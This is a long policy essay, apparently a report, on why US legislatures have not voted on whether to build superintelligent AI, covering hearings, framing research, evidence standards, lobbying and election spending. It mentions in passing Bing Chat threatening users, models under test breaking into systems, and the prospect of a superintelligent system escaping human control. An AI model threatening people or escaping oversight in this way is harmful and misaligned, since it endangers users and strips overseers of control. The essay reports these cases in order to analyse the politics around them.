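Finally, they could regulate what customers do with the system rather than the technology itself. Christina Montgomery of IBM recommended this to senators in 2023 under the name "precision regulation". The British government's policy of regulating most AI at the point of use is similar. This approach produces rules for hiring, medicine or policing, but these rules would not cover a developer that kept the system in its own laboratory, because it would have no customers.

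### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for assumptions of this kind in six "Oversight of AI" hearings that Richard Blumenthal's Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Three dealt with rules for AI in general, and the others with journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Leach classified the witnesses by affiliation and then sorted passages from about 15 hours of testimony into themes. The coding drew on Lukes's account of power over what people want and on the political theorist Langdon Winner's argument that common beliefs about technology affect how governments treat new inventions.

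Leach found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up. The first was that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the first hearing that his company's systems could not yet help cure cancer or solve climate change. At the next one, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification. People worried about AI also expected large benefits. Stuart Russell, who had called for a pause, put the cash value of AGI at at least $14 quadrillion.

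The second belief was that AI is inevitable, and the third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies promote the country's values and interests by building AI. Senator Chris Coons, for instance, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party and wanted AI that strengthened open markets and democracy. A senator with this concern has a reason to want American AI to spread, and may see a proposal to stop building it as a concession to China.

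Two of the three witnesses at the second hearing, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, had signed the open letter of March 2023. Blumenthal acknowledged at the hearing that some experts wanted a pause, but said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers. Leach concludes that a belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to dismiss laws that would slow AI development.

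This seems only partly right. The gold rush comparison was also an argument for rules, and Blumenthal later co-sponsored a bill to have the government test advanced AI. He may have been predicting what companies and other politicians would do, while still thinking that a law might stop them. But a subcommittee chair can help make such a prediction come true. He devoted none of the six hearings to a pause, although people who wanted one were available to testify.

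Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and gives a figure of ten out of sixteen, but also reports that 21 people testified. Of the 21 listed in the appendix, eight are labelled only as technology industry, three more have a current industry label alongside another one, and two had left the industry. The industry's share was therefore between 38% and 62%, depending on how the last five are counted. It was higher in the three hearings on general rules, where seven of the nine witnesses had a current industry label. One of those seven was Bengio, so the label is a poor guide to whether a witness wanted to slow AI down.

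The study has other limits. Leach appears to have coded the testimony without a second coder, and used representative examples instead of counting how often senators accepted or rejected each belief. Six hearings before one subcommittee are a small sample of what Congress did. Leach is openly critical of the industry, as the word "misunderstandings" in the title suggests, and a researcher who codes testimony with Lukes's theory in mind is likely to notice what the theory predicts. Most importantly, Leach did not measure whether any of this testimony changed a bill or a vote.

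Leach chose these early hearings because Winner wrote in 1980 that "by far the greatest latitude of choice exists the very first time" people introduce a technology. After that, equipment, investment and habits make the first choices hard to reverse. One of Winner's examples was a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers had developed. It favoured large farms that could afford it, and an estimated 32,000 jobs disappeared. An organization representing farm workers sued university officials for spending public money on it. The workers objected to a decision about what to develop. Many people thought of machines as neutral tools, however, and dismissed the critics as opponents of technology or progress, so the public debate became about whether progress was good.

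### How legislators responded to different frames

A field experiment gives better evidence of what gets a legislator's attention. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. They randomly sent each office one of six messages. Each message contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and emphasized either technological competition or ethics. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). The researchers recorded who clicked on links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

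Compared with the background message, stories increased engagement by 34% and expert information increased it by 28%. These are relative increases, so a hypothetical 3% response rate to the background message would correspond to about 4% for a story. Legislators were just as likely to engage with an ethical message as with one about competition, whatever their party. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more.

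In 2021, then, a story about China did not especially engage state legislators. This counts against the idea that the competition frame displaces other concerns simply because politicians find it more persuasive. But clicking on a link is very different from supporting a bill, and the emails did not address whether development should go ahead.

Members of Congress also used more than one frame in those years. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, searched 1,477 of their Twitter messages about AI from 2017 to 2019 for keywords on innovation, ethics and competition. Innovation keywords appeared in 417 messages, ethics keywords in 413 and competition keywords in 187, with some messages counted under more than one frame. The share of messages with ethics keywords grew fastest, from almost none at the start to about half by the end, while the share with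 competition keywords grew from almost none to about a quarter.

Schiff also compared these messages with 4.9 million from the public. In weeks when the public posted much more about AI than usual (one standard deviation more), members of Congress posted about 22% more, or only one or two extra messages a week. Messages about innovation showed a similar link, but the results for ethics and competition were not statistically significant. Schiff warns that the results don't prove causation, since outside events may have prompted both groups to post.

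Schiff's method could not have detected a debate about whether to build transformative AI. A message in which a member raised that question would have counted under one of the three frames if it contained a keyword, and under none otherwise. The lack of a fourth frame in the results is therefore not evidence that members never raised the question.

### Hearings and bills since 2025

*What Washington Says About AGI* (2026) offers more recent but rougher evidence. It used one AI model to search for public statements on AI by every member of Congress and another to score them. Few members had made statements that took AGI seriously, and there was no obvious difference between the parties. For 151 members, the search found nothing substantial on AI. The post describes both parties as fixated on China. It calls its method noisy, and a search of public statements would also miss members who took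 AGI seriously but had not said so.

Hearings about China have sometimes led members to the larger question. At the hearing where Krishnamoorthi showed his film clip, Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of a superintelligent system. Her colleague Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many committee members, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. In April 2026 a House roundtable on AI also turned to fears of destruction. However, most of the questions reported in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Representative Min, 2026) were about uses of AI, such as pornographic images of real people and chatbots that handle sensitive government data.

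A month earlier, a Senate Commerce subcommittee had held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help". Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* reports that the hearing deliberately turned the debate away from doomsday scenarios. Witnesses talked about help with diagnoses, industrial efficiency and labour shortages (PALTmed, 2026). The three meetings suggest that a frame affects which questions members ask first but does not stop them from asking others. They also show that the discussion depends heavily on who chooses the title and the witnesses.

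The civil liberties group ACLU (2026) and a centre at Brown University used computational methods to compare 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, introduced between 2023 and mid-April 2025. Researchers could use this kind of collection to count the bills that would have limited AI development itself, but no such count is known. *More than 1000 AI bills later, here's what states are actually doing*, from the think tank AEI, groups state bills by subjects such as transparency, child safety and biometrics. Legislators had considered 91 bills on transparency and labelling. AEI approved of states that dealt with fraud and deceptive advertising, where people already understand the harm, instead of trying to regulate "AI in the abstract".

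This pattern fits the frame of regulating uses, but framing may not be its cause. Few people were asking for a prohibition before late 2025, so legislators might have written the same bills however they thought about AI. Bills from 2026 onwards would be a better test, because by then there was a demand for a ban that legislators could take up or reinterpret.

### How much evidence to require

People know least about a technology in its early period, when Winner thought they had the most choice about it. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. He wrote that the state needed an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California had written to him opposing the bill, saying there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

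Casper and colleagues argue that legislators who set the standard of evidence too high may never get the evidence they are waiting for. Companies hold much of that evidence and publish what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the failure. Researchers also find it easier to study a model in a laboratory than to study its effects on society, and a harm without precedent leaves no data until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.

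They also compare the debate with earlier ones about tobacco and fossil fuels, in which companies delayed regulation by asking for more research. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

Their solution depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues think that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one. They think it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because rules on testing and reporting produce the missing evidence at a fairly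 low cost. They answer the objection that such rules will lead to stricter ones by pointing out that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers.

Defenders of a high standard also have a serious case. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of an AGI disaster because there are no past cases to compare it with. The investor Martin Casado wants regulators to establish first what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors ask for a high standard only when a policy is "highly committal". The comparison with tobacco does not refute these points, because smokers were already dying when the cigarette companies asked for more research, whereas nobody has yet observed a superintelligent system. If governments banned every technology for which someone could describe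 a catastrophe, they would ban many useful ones, and a mistaken ban on advanced AI could deprive patients of treatments it might have found.

The two sides are closer on development than they first appear. A ban on superintelligence would be substantive and highly committal, so Bommasani's group would require strong evidence for it, and Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence could be a reason to wait. Their argument supports a reporting law like SB 53, which Newsom signed the year after his veto, more than it supports a ban.

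But waiting for evidence works only if a legislature can still act once it has the evidence. With faulty hiring software, it can study the first thousand complaints and then write a rule. If a superintelligent system escaped human control, there might be no chance to write one afterwards. Less capable systems may give some warning, as the break-ins by models under test did in 2026. Voters could reasonably ask a legislator who wants more evidence before considering a ban what evidence would be enough. Without an answer, they cannot tell whether the legislator has a high standard or is refusing to consider the question.

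### Whether the frames are accurate

Politicians may use these frames simply because they believe them. Most members of Congress could not set a sensible threshold for computing power without expert help. Superintelligence is also hard to define in law. Leach notes that AGI has no precise definition. The companies trying to build it agree that it would do tasks that only humans have done before, but Google emphasizes cognitive tasks and OpenAI economically useful ones. The bills on superintelligence also vary in their wording. A vague criminal offence would be unfair to researchers who could not tell whether they were committing it. Colorado's pause on facial recognition was easier to write because people knew what the technology was.

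A bad definition is a good reason to vote against a particular bill but a weaker reason to avoid the subject. A legislature could vote on the principle and have a regulator work out the definition, or it could limit something measurable, such as the computing power used in training. Such a limit would catch some harmless systems and miss dangerous ones that needed less computing power.

The claim of inevitability is accurate about existing technology because, as Dally said, people anywhere can copy published algorithms. But training a more capable frontier model takes very large amounts of computing power, and few companies own that much. Governments can find and regulate those companies more easily than they can recall software.

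The evidence on China is more disputed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the race between the United States and China as largely a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West, and argues that the real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a similar conclusion from the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, but also warns that China may feel compelled to race if the idea takes hold, in which case American politicians could help to create the rival they describe. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reports that journalists who spoke privately to senior Biden officials found that every conversation about AI came back to China, so the politicians' fear seems to be more than a public pose.

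If the politicians are right that China is racing, that would be a strong argument against an American ban that did not bind China, and perhaps an argument for a treaty. But a legislator who accepted that argument could still vote against a ban, so the rivalry does not explain why there should be no vote.

Framing AI policy as the regulation of uses suits most of the harm AI has already done, such as fraud and faked sexual images. But it is poorly suited to superintelligence, because a developer could lose control of a system before selling it to anyone.

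Experts can settle some of these questions, or at least narrow the disagreement. They can test whether a model is able to break into a computer network, estimate how much computing power a rival has, and judge whether a method of control is likely to work. They cannot settle how much risk a country should accept. A simple calculation shows why. Let p be the probability of a disaster that a ban would prevent, L how bad the disaster would be, and C what society would give up by having the ban. The ban is worth its cost if

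p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L

Even if all experts agreed that the probability of disaster was 2%, two senators could vote differently on the ban. One thinks the disaster would be 100 times as bad as losing AI's benefits, so she accepts a risk of at most 1% and votes for the ban. The other thinks it would be 20 times as bad, so he accepts up to 5% and votes against. They disagree about how to weigh cures for people who are ill now against a risk to everyone, including people not yet born. Experts do not in fact agree on the probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can estimate it. The senators would then also have to decide how cautious to be about a danger of unknown size, which experts cannot decide for them.

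A legislature might still prefer to leave the decision to experts. Many voters would approve, since respondents to the Bryson Gillette survey preferred that scientific organizations and regulators decide whether to develop advanced AI. But legislators would have to vote to give experts that authority, for example by passing a law that let an agency refuse permission to build superintelligence. If the law only told the agency which tests to run, the companies would still make the decision.

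## Industry influence before a vote

A legislature that leaves decisions about AI to experts will rely on many people with ties to the industry. Casper and colleagues report that a large majority of academic computer scientists have worked for a big technology company or received money from one. Companies can also influence what comes to a vote by spending money on politics, making investments that governments are afraid to lose, and adopting voluntary rules that make a law seem less urgent. Most of the evidence on these influences comes from disputes over conduct rules, so it bears only indirectly on the development question.

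### Access and information

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets the government to serve it at the public's expense. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established companies want regulation because it keeps out competitors. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture more broadly, as industry influence that causes a policy outcome harmful to the public interest. Under this definition, capture can include getting a useful rule dropped as well as getting a rule adopted that rivals cannot afford to follow, but it does not include correcting a mistake in a bill.

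The researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe, but to nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, lobbying and other direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9. The former staffer said that companies preferred to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Others described companies offering their voluntary safety policies as a model for legislation, or asking for rules on particular uses rather than on general-purpose systems.

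Fifteen out of 17 is less conclusive than it sounds, because the experts chose from a list that already contained agenda-setting, and the researchers found some of them through referrals from people they knew. The experts were also describing what companies tried to do, and most of them did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. They named 14 goals for regulation, from preventing harm to legal certainty. None was to decide whether anyone should build these systems, though a question about the goals of regulation was unlikely to prompt that answer.

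Records of the AI Insight Forums show who had senators' attention. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held these nine closed meetings with three other senators between September and December 2023, and they heard from 165 guests (Lazzaro, 2023, *2023's most pleasant surprise*). At the first forum, 13 of the 22 reported guests were technology chief executives, according to the Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation*. More than 60 senators attended (Akin Gump, 2023, *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum*), but only the hosts could ask questions in the morning session, according to a schedule that Axios (2023) obtained. One expert told Wei and colleagues that Schumer's top aide had left for a policy job at Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives in the room.

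Later guest lists were broader. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, found that 13 of the 127 guests at the first seven forums came from labour unions. The eighth forum, on "doomsday scenarios", had 17 guests. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed the pause letter, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who considered the risk of disaster unacceptably high. At least six others worked for technology companies or invested in them. Schumer asked everyone to say in 30 seconds how likely they thought disaster from AGI was. Russell objected to the question, telling Miller that "it's a decision problem, and we need to decide the right thing". He also noticed that almost all the guests who put the probability at zero had a financial interest in AI.

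People who wanted a pause therefore had access to the forums, but few senators heard them. Miller lists only two senators, besides the four hosts, who attended any part of the eighth forum. The forum on national security that day drew five, so senators may have lost interest in the whole series. Miller's list of topics at the eighth forum includes AGI, regulatory bodies and thresholds of acceptable risk, but not a pause or a ban. In May 2024 the hosts published a roadmap that recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence and left most of the rules to the Senate's committees.

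Companies can also supply information in the written comments that federal agencies invite from the public. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. Comments from universities and civil society groups had more than twice as many citations as business comments of the same length. Business comments should have had the most if companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence. The researchers found little support for the claim that comments alone lead to capture. But they could not observe private meetings, and a company that officials already regard as expert may not need to cite sources.

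### Lobbying and election money

Washington lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. That total may overstate spending on AI lobbying, because it can include fees for other subjects in the same filing, or understate it, because it leaves out companies' in-house lobbyists. It also includes spending by groups in conflict with AI companies, such as the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection and paid its lobbyists over $1 million.

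The frontier developers spent less on lobbying than the older technology companies, but their spending grew quickly. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Quartz (2026) puts their spending at $1.97 million and $1.2 million in the second quarter, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) puts it at $2.11 million and $1.53 million in the third. Early in the year, Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together employed 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026).

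These sums show how much access companies wanted but not what they got for it. In the third quarter Anthropic lobbied on children's online safety, chip exports and the electricity costs of data centres, among other subjects, and OpenAI on cybersecurity tests and safety oversight. Infobae does not mention lobbying on a ban on superintelligence, although Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced one that quarter. A press summary may have left it out. According to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026), a filing does not reveal which side a company took on a bill. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought companies were seeking government support for AI as much as trying to prevent rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

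Election money can affect legislators who never meet a lobbyist. A super PAC is a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate that spending with candidates. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI in the 2026 midterms. The spending figures and results in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two races were still undecided.

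| Network | Main backers | Aim | Spending | Candidates elected to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Light national rules | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 |
| Public First | Anthropic and other supporters of AI safety | Stricter oversight | Over $63 million | 10 of 17 |

Public First had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, when Scripps News published *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Leading the Future's higher success rate is misleading because it backed many candidates in safe seats. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. They spent $50.7 million on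 primaries, where fewer people vote and money can do more to make a candidate known.

The best-known contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, the main author of New York's RAISE Act, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. A state legislator who followed that race might well decide not to sponsor an AI bill, an anticipated reaction that would leave no record. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of big technology companies, said the Leading the Future network had set out to intimidate lawmakers, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

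The November results gave legislators reasons to worry about voters instead. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who had written AI laws in Colorado and California, won House seats with Public First's help. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Darline Graham, a Republican senator, lost in conservative South Carolina despite $4.8 million from committees linked to the industry. Industry money did not always buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, but he then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed.

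The two networks mainly disagreed over whether national rules should override state laws, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. People in the AI industry financed both networks, and neither is known to have campaigned for a vote on whether to build superintelligence. The money may have narrowed the debate to conduct rules simply because nobody spent comparable sums on a ban.

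### Investment that governments want to keep

Companies might not need to lobby at all. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business has a privileged position in every market economy. Private companies decide how much to invest and how many people to hire, and elected officials need those decisions to turn out well. Governments can forbid companies to do things but can't order them to invest, so officials learn to offer inducements and avoid whatever might scare investors off. In *The Market as Prison* (1982), Lindblom added that the punishment for a reform that business dislikes is automatic, and no one has to threaten or even intend it. Managers who expect lower profits invest less, people lose their jobs, and voters blame the government.

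Something similar may have happened in Gary, where residents had reason to think they might lose their jobs if the air was cleaned up. With AI, the investments at stake are national. Nvidia's market value rose from $1.2 trillion at the end of 2023 to about $6 trillion in October 2026, according to Infobae, and Bloomberg Government describes the Trump administration's support for a $500 billion infrastructure project. A duty to publish a safety plan would hardly affect these sums, but a ban on superintelligence could affect them a great deal, to the extent that investors are paying for what future models might do. If Lindblom is right, legislatures will pass conduct rules and avoid the development question.

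The prediction is correct, but low demand and gridlock would have led to the same result. A better test is whether politicians avoided harming AI investment even when voters favoured doing so, and often they did not. In Texas and Ohio, both central to the data-centre boom, Democrats used voters' unease about it to defeat Republican incumbents, Miller and colleagues report. In the same election, many localities voted to restrict data centres. The federal government had also halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model in June because of cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS.

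Lindblom could reply that these cases barely test his argument. A city that refuses a data centre loses little, because the site employs few people once it is running, and the company will build elsewhere. Temporarily halting one model does not change what investors expect from AI in general. A national ban would be the first real test, and no legislature has reached that point. House Speaker Mike Johnson cited competition with China, not investment, when he rejected a moratorium, although he may have had both in mind.

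A slump in AI investment could provide another test. If investment fell sharply for unrelated reasons and legislatures then became more willing to vote on the development question, that would suggest fear of losing the investment had been holding them back. HR NEWS reports that on 29 October, progressives in the House introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the boom collapsed.

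### Voluntary rules

Companies can also try to prevent a law by adopting part of it themselves. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett set out a model of this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), a study of pollution. A simplified version shows how it works. Let B be the benefit that campaigners expect from a law, v the benefit they already get from voluntary rules, p their chance of getting the law passed, and K what the campaign would cost them. They will campaign only if

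p × (B − v) > K

Suppose the law would be worth 100 to the campaigners, their chance of success is 30%, and a campaign would cost 15. Without voluntary rules, the expected gain is 30, so they campaign. If companies adopt rules worth just over 50, the law would add less than 50, so the expected gain falls below 15 and the campaigners don't campaign. The companies have then avoided the law by providing about half of its value. Campaigners may be better off too, since they get that half for certain and without paying for a campaign.

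The model works less well for a ban. A person who thinks nobody should build superintelligence gets almost nothing from a promise to test it carefully, so v is close to zero and she still has a reason to campaign. But to win a vote, she would need allies who are mainly worried about safety, and voluntary rules might satisfy them. The companies could then weaken the campaign without offering its strongest supporters anything.

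In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House, and others joined later. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test their systems before release, share information about risks, and protect their models from theft. Schumer mentioned the commitments after the first Insight Forum. One expert in the study by Wei and colleagues thought that such announcements in effect set the agenda for regulation, though the paper notes that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

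Voluntary rules can also make a law easier to pass. Several developers had already published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks before California's SB 53 required the largest ones to do so. A legislator who turns existing practice into law faces less opposition, and companies that already comply may welcome a rule that binds their competitors. The model predicts the opposite outcome, but the resulting law still concerns how developers conduct themselves.

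The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 came when much more was at stake. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed to internal controls, board oversight and external audits. Donald Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The Accord cannot explain why there was no vote before that date, and senators had been predicting since mid-September that no AI bill would move. Nor did it noticeably calm the public. In an exit poll five weeks later, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. The Accord might still have influenced legislators, and the best evidence would be a committee chair citing it as a reason to cancel a hearing.

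### When business tends to win

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, argues that companies have more influence over issues that few voters care about. It compares rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed. Few voters cared about takeovers, so politicians had little to gain from learning about them and deferred to managers, who understood them well. Executive pay was different because it made people angry. Once an issue attracts wide and lasting attention, politicians can win votes by opposing business, and lobbying and expertise matter less.

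If Culpepper is right, AI companies should do best on technical matters that few people follow, such as the definition of a covered model or the wording of a liability clause, and worse when an issue becomes a public cause. The Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws fits this prediction, since opponents had turned a provision deep inside a budget bill into a dispute about children and musicians. The local votes on data centres also fit, since residents could see the site and read their electricity bills.

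Before late 2025, voters paid little attention to the development question, so companies should have had the advantage. But they had no need to use it. Managers had to sit on committees to help write takeover rules, whereas AI companies could build more capable AI without any new rule. Culpepper's theory therefore explains why politicians felt little pressure to act in those years, but it does not show that companies did anything to keep the question from a vote. The theory predicts that the companies' influence over the question would shrink as AI became a bigger election issue during 2026.

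### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 shows how quiet and public influence worked on one bill. Wiener, then a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

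OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several trade associations opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting some of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI, supported the bill, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The industry was therefore divided over conduct rules two years before the midterms.

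Opponents got their first concessions in August 2024, when the bill went through the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. Wiener accepted amendments that removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, a weaker standard than the original "reasonable assurance". The attorney general also lost the power to sue over poor safety practices before they had caused harm or an imminent threat. Culpepper would expect companies to succeed on technical points like these.

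The opponents lost the recorded votes by wide margins. The Senate passed the original bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. In late August the Assembly passed the amended version by about three to one, and the Senate approved the changes by a similar margin. But Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He asked for more evidence and objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, whatever their use, and that smaller models could prove just as dangerous. He also noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. That concern is consistent with Lindblom's argument, but it doesn't prove that Newsom would have signed the bill if the companies had been based elsewhere.

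Newsom's argument was reasonable, since a threshold of cost or computing power is a crude measure of danger. His veto was also an open decision by an accountable official rather than a nondecision, and it came after members of both chambers had voted on the bill.

Like the EU's AI Act, SB 1047 did not put the development of superintelligence to a vote, since a company that met the bill's requirements could still have tried to build it. The bill's supporters included companies that were trying to build superintelligence and people who wanted them to stop.

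### Companies that asked for rules

In September 2026 several AI companies seemed to want the regulation that critics accused them of preventing. On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the company wanted to work with Congress on national safety regulation before the session ended (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Three days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the industry must slow down. Stanciuc recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and that Musk added his support. Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, said he had never known an industry to ask for regulation.

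Critics of the nondecision thesis can take these statements at face value and argue that leading developers who were asking for rules and a slower pace can hardly have kept AI off the agenda. Congress failed to act even with their encouragement, which suggests that its own procedures and divisions were the main obstacle. This is a strong objection to any account in which the companies controlled Congress.

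The statements are weaker evidence about earlier years. Companies that supported regulation in public were often much less supportive in private, according to Wei and colleagues. OpenAI and Anthropic also spent record sums on lobbying in the quarter when their leaders made these appeals. The spending may be consistent with the appeals, because a company that wants a law also needs lobbyists. But none of the three men is known to have asked for a vote on whether to build superintelligence.

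Another explanation is that companies wanted rules on conduct and regarded development itself as settled. This fits the issues they lobbied on, the aims of both super PAC networks and the terms of the Accord. It also makes OpenAI look less inconsistent. Brockman was helping to finance Leading the Future while Lehane asked for national regulation, but both could have been content with a single national law that was not too strict. A company can want a law like that for ordinary reasons, such as avoiding 50 different sets of state rules or reassuring customers after a security failure.

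A more suspicious version of this explanation, which goes back to Stigler, is that large developers want rules that small rivals cannot afford to follow. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that legislators who regulate in haste may invite this kind of capture, because they depend on the companies for expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues, however, that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades. One economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought the theory made little sense for frontier AI, because training a model may cost billions of dollars, which already keeps out most rivals.

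The companies may also have been divided, with some wanting a slowdown that would bind everyone. Suppose two developers must each choose whether to slow down or race. The numbers are what each choice is worth to developer A and developer B, in that order.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by racing than by slowing down, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both slowed down. A law that penalized racing by more than 1 would make slowing down the better choice for each. Two profit-seeking companies could therefore sincerely ask for such a law and keep racing until it passed.

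This would explain why leaders of competing companies made the same appeal within a day, and why over a thousand employees had asked the government in July to help build the means to slow down. OpenAI was also lobbying for antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Developers that agree to slow down may need such protection, although it could equally be meant for exchanging security warnings. The industry was also divided. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly to Brockman's donations that he withdrew a planned $25 million, according to NDTV Profit.

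The companies' wish for conduct rules explains more of the record from 2023 to mid-2026, but it does not fully explain the September appeals, which called for a slower pace and so for a limit on development itself. A law imposing a pause would pass the test for a vote on the development question, but an agreement among companies to move more carefully towards the same goal would not. The companies' intentions would be clearer if one of them asked a committee chair to schedule a vote on a binding pause, or lobbied against one.

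## Speed of development and policy drift

A simple explanation for the missing vote is that AI developed faster than legislatures could respond, even if nobody obstructed anything. The heads of several AI companies lent support to this explanation in September 2026 when they asked for a slower pace. Political scientists have a related but more exact concept, policy drift, in which a policy's effects change because circumstances changed and nobody updated the rules. Drift can result from obstruction or neglect, so applying the concept to AI requires finding out which occurred.

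### How a policy drifts

Suppose a legislature sets a minimum wage of $10 an hour and does not link it to prices. After ten years of 3% inflation, the wage buys only what $7.44 bought at the start, so the lowest-paid workers have taken a pay cut of about a quarter that no member voted for. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, use the American minimum wage as their example and point out that people who want such a change need only prevent an update.

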